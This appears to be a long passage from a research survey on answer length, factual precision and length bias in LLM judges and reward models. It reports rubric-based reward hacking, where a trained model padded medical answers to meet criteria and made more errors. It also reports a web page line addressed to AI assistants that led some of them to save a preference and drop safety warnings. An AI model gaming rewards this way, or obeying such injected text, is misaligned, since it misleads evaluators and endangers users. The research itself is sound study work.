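Suppose a long answer makes 40 true claims and 10 false ones, and a short answer makes 18 true claims and no false ones.

| | Precision | Recall, K = 20 | F1@20 | Recall, K = 40 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Short answer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

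The short answer scores higher if the user wants K = 20 facts and much lower if the user wants K = 40. The long answer starts to score higher at K = 23.

K also determines how much the score rewards guessing. While an answer has fewer than K true claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, and one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. With K at 40, the short answer scores 0.62, so adding any claim with a more than 31% chance of being true raises its expected score. Once an answer has K true claims, only precision affects the score. Training on F1@K would therefore encourage a policy to keep writing, and to guess, until its answer had K true claims.

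*VERISCORE* sets K for each subject area to the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses, so adding wordier models can raise K and lower the scores of short answers. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead collects reference facts from retrieved documents and uses a model to rate each fact's relevance and centrality. Its weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers divided by the total importance of all the reference facts, so omitting a date of birth can lower the score more than omitting a hobby.

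They also compared six models using unweighted recall. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini had slightly higher recall (44.4% against 42.6%) but much lower precision (28.6% against 38.6%). Both precision figures are low partly because any claim that the retrieved documents don't mention counts against the model, even if it is true.

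### How precision changes with length

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran a more controlled test. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 concepts, varying only the requested word count. Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. Precision on the concept descriptions fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

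Accuracy declines slightly as the biographies get longer. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the longest biographies' 400 extra words were true. At that rate, a biography that went from 20 claims to 100 would gain about 72 true claims and 8 false ones. Most readers who wanted a full biography would accept that, but someone planning to act on a single detail might not.

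Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes cause later ones, but when the researchers planted an error in the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). Another was that a long preceding text makes the model less accurate, but the accuracy of a 200-word section on the person's career stayed at about 92.5% whether 100 or 400 words on early life came before it.

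The explanation that the evidence supported was that longer answers exhaust the model's reliable knowledge. GPT-4o was 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on each. The accuracy lost to extra length should therefore depend on how much reliable knowledge the model has about the subject, so a fixed length limit would be too strict for some questions and too loose for others.

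Most claims in a biography don't depend on each other, so one wrong date has little effect on the accuracy of the next paragraph. In mathematics, a bad opening often ruins the rest of a solution because later steps build on earlier ones.

Added text can be much less accurate than this when a model has little source text to work from. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite physicians' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, and their precision was 12 to 23 points lower than for long originals for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%.

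### Training models to be factual at length

The easiest way to raise precision is to write less, since an answer with a single true claim has perfect precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the reference answer}]$$

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of GRPO, using a reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance. To score relevance, a model judge compared each answer with one from Llama before this training. They averaged the results over six benchmarks.

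| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate over original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

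When training rewarded precision and relevance, the model made fewer claims than the original (about 40 against 46), but a larger number of them were true. Training can therefore improve both precision and the number of true facts, so the trade-off between length and precision is not fixed.

The precision-only reward made answers less relevant but no less detailed. The "+1" in the denominator may partly explain why detail did not fall, because a single true claim scores only 0.5 and thirty true claims score 0.97. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. A later reproducibility study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), found the same kind of drift off topic even with a relevance term, which could add at most 0.1 to the reward.

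In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with two rewards, alone or together: a truthfulness score for the answer's claims and a checklist of facts that the base model can already state correctly. These are the results on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

| Reward | Precision | Recall, K = 32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
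| Base model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.422 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.508 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.568 |

On LongFact, training with the truthfulness reward did not reduce recall below the base model's, but a judge preferred the resulting answers in only 36.8% of comparisons, compared with 94.6% for the combined reward.

### When a rubric rewards coverage

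Counting true claims gives a trivial fact the same weight as a central one. A rubric avoids this by listing what the answer to a particular question should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that rewarding strict support from sources led to cautious answers that left out requested content, and that question-specific rubrics kept more of that content.

Rubrics can also push a policy too far towards coverage. In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own list of weighted criteria. GPT-OSS-120B marked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the share of the total weight it earned. Over training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

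Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished presence criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms, from absence criteria, such as making no incorrect medical statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Across eight stages of training, after subtracting each prompt's average, response length had a correlation of 0.525 with meeting presence criteria and −0.005 with meeting absence criteria.

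Three frontier models then compared the trained model's responses with the base model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. They also rated both sets of responses from 1 to 7.

| Rating without the rubric | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
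| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The fall in factual correctness could have occurred without a rise in the share of false claims, because the judges' instructions define the scale by the number of errors. A response gets a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four. If a response with 20 claims and one error grows to 60 claims at the same error rate, it contains three errors and drops from 5 to 3, although its precision is still 95%. Mahmoud and colleagues' counts are consistent with this explanation, since meeting more presence criteria was correlated with more incorrect claims (0.204) but not with a higher error rate (−0.008). The number of errors may matter more than the rate to a patient who might act on any one of the claims.

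The instructions also told the judges to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so the scoring was not neutral about length. Any model judge's scores are also an imperfect measure of quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues warn that the link between presence criteria, length and errors is correlational. Length and presence scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate in this kind of analysis. A direct test would retrain the model with different criteria weights or with more criteria that penalize errors.

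The other runs suggest that length explains only part of the decline in quality. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini marked the criteria, medical responses grew 4.1-fold instead of 2.8-fold, and overall quality fell by 2.26 points instead of 0.95. On science prompts, responses grew 2.4-fold and quality fell by 1.65 points with the weaker grader, compared with 1.6-fold and 0.31 points with the stronger one. Within each field, quality fell more when responses grew more. But quality fell more in the science run with the weaker grader than in the medical run with the stronger one, even though the science responses grew less.

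The declines were also smaller on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The same trained model's responses were 1.7 times as long as the base model's on this benchmark, and factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24.

### What short answers leave out

Asking for short answers can also reduce accuracy. *Phare* (2025) found that most models gave more false information when instructed to answer concisely. Language models judged the answers and might have been biased toward longer ones, so the researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand. They found three wrong verdicts on the 50 concise answers and three on the 50 others. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, but the tasks differ. For instance, correcting a user's false belief may take more words than going along with it.

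Short answers can also be entirely true and still dangerous. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five AI assistants that keep notes about their users. Each of the 100 everyday questions came with two or three critical items, meaning information that would change the user's decision or protect them. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The critical items are the danger of carbon monoxide indoors and the need to keep the generator away from doors and windows.

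Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory, stating that the user prefers short, simple answers. The table shows the share of answers that left out at least one critical item.

| Assistant | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

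Between 78% and 96% of the answers with omissions gave no sign that anything was missing. Omissions were even more common when the preference for short answers came from a web page that the user had asked the assistant to summarize. A line on the page, addressed to AI assistants, said that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this preference every time, and 93% and 84% of their later answers, respectively, lacked a critical item. Gemini's whole answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning," which would pass a check of precision.

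To see how much of the loss came from brevity, Cahyono compared 5,000 answers with and without memory notes saying that the user prefers short answers, is anxious about details, or both. Answers with such a note were 14 points more likely to miss a critical item. A regression adjusting for scenario and word count reduced the difference to 3 points (95% interval 1 to 6). By this estimate, nearly four-fifths of the effect came from the notes making the answers shorter. At equal length, Gemini and DeepSeek were still 10 and 6 points more likely to miss a critical item when given a note, while the other three models showed no clear difference.

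With a note in memory, all five assistants preserved critical items better than optional ones. The share Gemini kept fell from 88% to 70% for critical items and from 45% to 23% for optional ones. A short answer can still include the warning. With the ordinary preference for brevity, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and told the user to stay at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors, though it did not mention carbon monoxide.

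It is still unclear whether these omissions lead people to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna simulated the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. The rate probably varied so little because the model could supply much of the missing information itself. No human readers took part, and no subject experts checked the critical items.

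Cahyono also had the assistant list what the user must know before it saw the user's preferences, then write a short answer that included those points. When the memory described an anxious user who likes brevity and the question asked for a simple answer, this cut the share of answers missing a critical item from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. The other three models also improved, but all five still missed critical items more often than they did with no preference in memory.

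## Why is the trade-off harder to measure without a verifier?

When longer answers to an open-ended question get higher scores, the judge may be rewarding length, or the longer answers may be better. A researcher can't determine which from the scores alone, however many there are.

The earlier formula, in which a score equals true quality plus a fixed bonus for every hundred words, can describe any judge, whether a person, a reward model or a language model. Let $g$ be that bonus, which is the length bias, and let $a$ be the change in true quality for every hundred words among the responses to a prompt. A researcher who plots scores against length will find a slope of $a+g$, but cannot tell from the plot how much of it comes from each term. The table shows three ways to get a slope of 0.3, using illustrative numbers.

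| Change in true quality, $a$ | Length bias, $g$ | Observed slope | Bias after subtracting 0.3 per hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

In the first row, the judge was unbiased, and the correction penalizes useful content. In the third, longer answers are slightly worse, perhaps because they go off topic, and the judge still favors them after the correction. The corrected scores are uncorrelated with length in all three cases, so a researcher who used that as the test of success would conclude each time that the correction had worked.

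On a mathematics problem, we can measure $a$ separately by using a verifier to check how often responses of each length are correct. If correctness is all that matters, any slope among the responses the verifier accepts is $g$.

A second judge cannot replace a verifier, because comparing two judges shows only the difference in how much they overrate length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, measured their preference for longer responses relative to people's. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 points stronger and LLaMA-3.3-70B's was 9.9 points stronger, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored length about 2 points less than people did. When a judge and people rate the same responses, $a$ is the same for both and cancels, so the difference is the judge's $g$ minus the people's. If people overrate length by 10 points, then Qwen2.5-7B, which looks almost unbiased, overrates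 it by about 8.

Without a verifier, measuring length bias requires another way to hold quality constant. *Penalizing Length* (2025) does this for programs that rate machine translations. It defines the bias at a given length as the average score minus the true quality, and it compares translations built to have the same true quality, so any trend with length must be bias. The programs' scores became more biased as translations got longer. But a request for advice has no equivalent of the source text, which determines what a translation should contain. Every substitute for a verifier in open-ended tasks therefore has to assume something about quality.

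### Removing length by regression

The best-known substitute is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the judge's preference at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* starts with the judge's actual verdicts and fits a logistic regression for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

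The first term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. The second depends on the difference in length between the model's response and the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a huge gap has little more effect than a large one, and the coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length helps this model against this baseline. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and the $\psi$ values let the effect of difficulty vary between models. The method then removes the length term, recalculates the probability for each of the 805 instructions and averages the results.

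Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.2, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is 64% with the length term and 45% without it, so the method attributes 19 points to length. Those points may reflect bias, useful content, or both. The method estimates $\phi$ by comparing the instructions on which the model wrote more than the baseline with those on which it wrote less. If the model wrote more when it had a useful step or warning to add, $\phi$ includes the value of that content, and the method removes it. In the notation above, $\phi$ then includes the effect of $a$ as well as $g$.

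The paper calls length an "undesirable" mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length but shouldn't. Useful content that takes words to write also makes a response longer, so it affects the verdict through length too. The paper lists its aim, comparing responses as if they were equally long, as a simplifying assumption.

One of its own tests shows the length term capturing differences in quality. The test truncated GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. The truncated responses lost because they contained almost nothing, but the regression attributed the losses to length and corrected for them. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw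 rate.

Another test asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the request, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The paper counts the narrower range as a success, arguing that a benchmark shouldn't depend so heavily on how wordy a model is told to be. That is reasonable if the responses were equally good, but if the concise ones left out things readers needed, part of the raw gap reflected a real difference in quality.

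The closer match with Chatbot Arena's ranking is also inconclusive, because Arena's votes include people's own preference for length. At most, the match suggests that the correction removed the amount by which the judge's preference for length exceeded people's. The improvement, measured on 38 models, was also only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.07).

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. Chatbot Arena estimates each model's strength with a Bradley-Terry regression. Style control adds four features to that regression: the differences between the two responses in length and in numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for the two responses, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger gap than 500 against 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient,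 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

This regression gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient depends on how a model's results vary from vote to vote. Suppose a model gives one visitor a full answer and another a two-line refusal. The refusal will probably lose, and because it is short, the regression will attribute part of that loss to length. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that length may go together with substantive quality. Its example is a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which could both improve and lengthen the answer. Arena repeated the caveat when it later added a control for emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking of this type, which adjusts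 for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is the easiest of these to justify, because it isn't part of the answer.

### Comparing at equal length

A researcher can compare only responses of similar length instead of correcting for length afterwards. Hu and colleagues, who attribute the preference for long responses mainly to the information they contain, built a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca that does this. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers, one in each length band from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge compares each response with the reference in the same length band.

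The table shows win rates for the concise and detailed GPT-4 responses from the earlier test, and for responses to a third prompt, which asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Prompt | People, usual reference | Length-controlled, usual reference | People, matched reference | Model judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
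| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

When the references are matched for length, the model judge's verdicts come within about a point of people's. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the length-controlled rate, which differs from people's verdicts on the usual references by 7 to 24 points. This contrast is unfair because the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length. A better comparison is with people's verdicts on the matched references, from which the rate differs by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

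The last of these gaps is still troubling. At similar lengths, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical responses 58.9% of the time, but their length-controlled rate is slightly below the baseline. Controlling for length seems to have removed some real quality. Alternatively, the matched references may have been weaker than usual because GPT-4 had to write them to a set word count. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a response to fit a length may change its quality.

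Matching responses and references by length helps when comparing models. Direct preference optimization raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. If the references in each length band are equally good for their length, longer responses account for about a sixth of the larger model's AlpacaEval gain and a third of the smaller model's.

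However, it can't measure the trade-off. When two responses are equally long, $a$ and $g$ both drop out of the difference between their scores. The difference then reflects how good each response is for its length, but not whether that length was sensible. A 150-word reply that omits one safety warning can beat one of the same length that omits two. In the table, the same concise responses did almost three times as well with people when the competing responses were also short.

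### Changing only the length

A more direct approach is to rewrite a response at a different length and see how the score changes. In mathematics, a verifier can confirm that the final answer is unchanged, but the rewrite may still alter other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to account for this in *RATE*. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever it was asked to change, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the intended change with the effect of cleaner text.

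The solution is to rewrite the response twice. Suppose a long response with some typing errors scores 3.0, where its extra length adds 0.4 points and the errors subtract 0.5. If a language model shortens the response and also fixes the errors, the rewrite scores 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.5, or 3.1. Comparing it with the original suggests that extra length slightly lowers the score. If the language model then expands the short version again, the result scores 3.5. Neither rewrite has errors, so the difference between them is 0.4, the correct effect of length.

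The same procedure could resolve the doubt about GSM8K and RM-Bench, where many comparisons paired original text with a rewrite. It assumes that the accidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the intended change.

The first assumption is hard to satisfy for length in open-ended text. Shortening an essay usually removes points, and lengthening one usually adds some, so changes in content depend on the direction of the rewrite. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel these changes, and the result is again $a+g$ for whatever content the rewriter added or removed. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the rewriting instruction determines which attribute the experiment changes.

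*RewardExplainer* (2026) hints that the quality of a rewrite generally depends on whether a feature is added or removed. When a language model was simply asked to add or remove a feature of a response, GPT-5-mini rated the additions 9.38 out of 10 for quality but the removals only 7.97. A more careful procedure raised the removal rating to 9.32. These ratings also come from model judges. If a judge has to confirm that a longer version of an essay is no better than the original, the experiment depends on the kind of judgment it was meant to test.

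*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 responses with versions that added elaboration but no new facts. It explicitly assumed that a judge sensitive to quality would call a tie or slightly prefer the original. Three of its five judges preferred the expansions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude scored −0.12. In a second set of pairs, where the longer response was more complete, these four judges chose it between 88% and 100% of the time.

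The second set can't reveal a length bias on its own, because a judge that only counted words would also get it right. Used together, the two sets separate a preference for elaboration from the ability to recognize a complete answer. The first set still relies on the assumption that elaboration without new facts is worth nothing, which is false for a beginner who needs an idea explained twice.

### Supplying a right answer

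Another strategy is to convert open-ended tasks into a form that a program can check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* turned about 20,000 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets into multiple-choice questions. The model being trained sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B, and a program checks the answer.

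The program is a verifier in that it checks the letter without error. But the correct letter is the response that the original annotator preferred, so reformulating the task makes the annotators' length preference part of the answer key. If the longer response won 60% of the pairs, a model that always picks the longer one scores 60%, and the check can't show whether those responses were better.

Training on these questions alone also caused response length to collapse. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary RLHF on a small set of prompts, with a weight of 0.1, which reintroduced a reward model. With the combined method, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 40.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.5 for RLHF alone, and its responses were about as long. The reformulation may therefore be a good way to train a model, but it doesn't measure the value of length.

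An official answer to an exam question is closer to a real verifier. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Each grader had the examiners' published scoring guidance, which included an official answer for most questions. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, which on its own would suggest a severe length bias. But the models that wrote more did not get higher scores overall, and Lin concludes that the graders had no preference for length.

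This may be an example of the first row of the table at the start, where quality explains the whole slope, but the comparison between models doesn't prove it. If the wordier models also gave worse answers, a length bias could have offset their lower quality, which would have hidden the bias in the comparison. That is hard to rule out with only six configurations from two model families and no human grading of the answers.

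### Lawyers and the longer document

*JudgmentBench* went furthest in testing expert judgment where no official answer exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision and completeness. Practicing lawyers compared the documents in pairs and chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. That document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so almost no pairs could separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

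The researchers then created such cases by keeping the excellent document from a pair and having the same model write a longer version of the weaker one. They aimed to reverse the length difference, so if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

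To estimate how much of the original preference depended on length, *JudgmentBench* divides the advantage above 50% into a length component $L$ and a remainder $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is therefore associated with length, leaving 7.0 points. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 43% to 94%, which is probably too narrow because it ignores that many comparisons involved the same task.

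The calculation assumes that being longer helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed. But the weaker document was a new text, and with 1,400 words to fill, the model may have added useful analysis. If improvements unrelated to the length effect reduced the excellent document's advantage by 10 points, $L$ would be only 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If the rewriting instead made the weaker document worse by the same amount, $L$ would be 18.3 points, or 90%.

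Even with perfect symmetry, $L$ would not measure bias. Good legal work often involves considering unusual cases, fine distinctions and details, which take words. If the extra length on either side contained some of this, $L$ includes its value. The researchers therefore describe the 66% as associated with length, not as bias. Their experiment shows that the lawyers' preference depended heavily on which document was longer, but not to what extent the lawyers were right.

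Another of their results casts doubt on the simple formula with a constant $g$. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (at least 962 words). A fixed bonus per word would produce a much clearer rise. The lawyers may have reacted more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

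### What better judges would change

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure directly in open-ended generation. After moving from school mathematics to open-ended prompts, they relied on the within-prompt correlation and length-controlled win rates, neither of which can separate $a$ from $g$.

Better judges would remove part of the difficulty. A judge that reliably detected repetition, false claims and missing warnings would need to rely less on length, so its $g$ should be smaller. It could also make rewriting experiments more trustworthy by checking whether a longer version had gained or lost anything of value. Lin found that more capable graders were no more reliable when they had the official answer, but that the amount of reasoning a grader did began to matter once Lin removed the answer. Extra ability is therefore most likely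 to help where no verifier exists.

It is also hard to show that one judge is better than another, because judges are usually evaluated by how often they agree with people, who have a length preference too. Experimenters can partly solve this by planting errors in a response or deliberately omitting content, so that they know which response is worse.

A better judge would not fix the statistical corrections. If a judge had no length bias, the whole slope would be $a$, and length control would subtract only quality. Matching would still ignore the choice of length, and multiple-choice questions would still take their answers from old labels.

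*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts don't determine how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and whether they are using a phone, a laptop or a voice assistant. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the prompt. In its benchmark, a response that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and a model judge compares the rest. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time.

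The word limit makes one part of an open-ended task verifiable, since a program can count words. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the benchmark uses the length of the shortest response from three strong models, which may not be the length a user would want. Without a stated limit, users differ in how much they value an extra paragraph, so one prompt can have several correct values of $a$.

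## How can a reward model be made less sensitive to length?

Any correction for length has to assume how much extra reward a longer response should get. Most published methods assume that it should get none on average, and they remove whatever relation they find between reward and length. A few try to use the prompt or rewritten responses to estimate how much length should count. Some methods change the training pairs or the training loss, while others take a trained reward model and, without retraining it, adjust its scores or the internal values used to compute them.

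### Changing the training pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, created training pairs in which only length or only content changes, so that the two would be less correlated in the training data. They took 50,000 pairs from public preference data in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but added or deleted filler and repetition until the response was about as long as the other response in the pair. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information. A small classifier checked whether the meaning had changed as intended and rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites.

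Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-word response A to a 100-word response B. If a 100-word version of A loses to B, the original preference seems to have depended on length. Kim and colleagues made several such rewrites for each pair and flagged the 47% of pairs in which more than half of the comparisons flipped. For each flagged pair, they added the shortened A and B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also added pairs in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content, to train the reward model to rely on content when length doesn't differ.

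The method assumes that a language model can shorten a response without losing anything of value. It also assumes that the reward model chooses correctly once the lengths match, since no person labels the new pairs. If shortening A removed a useful step, the reward model would be right to reject the shortened version, and the flip would not be evidence of length bias.

PPO training with the retrained reward model produced a policy whose responses were 45% shorter than those of a policy trained with the original reward model. The new policy also beat Llama-2-7B-Chat more often, with a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, up from 19.0%, and a raw win rate of 32.6%, up from 28.5%.

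The reward model's own test scores are less convincing. On RewardBench, where it chooses between two responses and guessing would score 50%, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but accuracy on the chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Retraining removed the preference for long responses but left the model close to guessing on these tests. Accuracy on the factual questions in RewardBench 2 did rise, from 36.4% to 46.1%, where guessing would score 25%. Shorter responses alone don't explain the better policy either, because a policy that Kim and colleagues trained with an earlier correction, ODIN, wrote equally short responses and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%.

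### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the training pairs alone and changed the reward model. Instead of the usual single linear layer at the end, ODIN has two, called heads, which read the same internal state and produce a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_2\,|w_Q\cdot w_L|$$

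where $\Delta$ means the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of training examples, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The first term makes the two scores jointly predict the label. The middle term pushes the length score to track length and the quality score to ignore it, and the last keeps the heads from using the same information. Once training ends, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$ to train the policy.

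Preference labels don't determine how a score divides between quality and length, so ODIN uses the split in which the two are uncorrelated. If thorough responses are better, some of the credit for thoroughness goes to the length head, which the developer discards. Each batch also contains many prompts, so the loss acts on the correlation across the whole batch rather than among responses to the same prompt.

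A policy can win more comparisons just by writing more, so Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each method and compared the best score each method achieved at a given response length. ODIN's policies did better at the same length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, whether the training algorithm was PPO or the simpler ReMax. This held even though they searched a wider range of settings for the ordinary reward model, including capped rewards and length penalties during policy training.

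### Letting the prompt decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to treating every query alike. They argue that "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" calls for a direct answer, while people who ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old usually want more detail. Their reward model keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

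$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

If $p(x)$ is 0 for the garlic question and 0.8 for the request for an explanation, a response whose length score is one point higher gains nothing on the first and 0.8 points on the second. The model learns $p(x)$ from the same preference labels as everything else, without separate labels for which queries need long answers. If annotators overrate length on some topic, $p(x)$ will therefore reflect their mistake.

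Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and compared their method with two uniform corrections: ODIN and the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried.

| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
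| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

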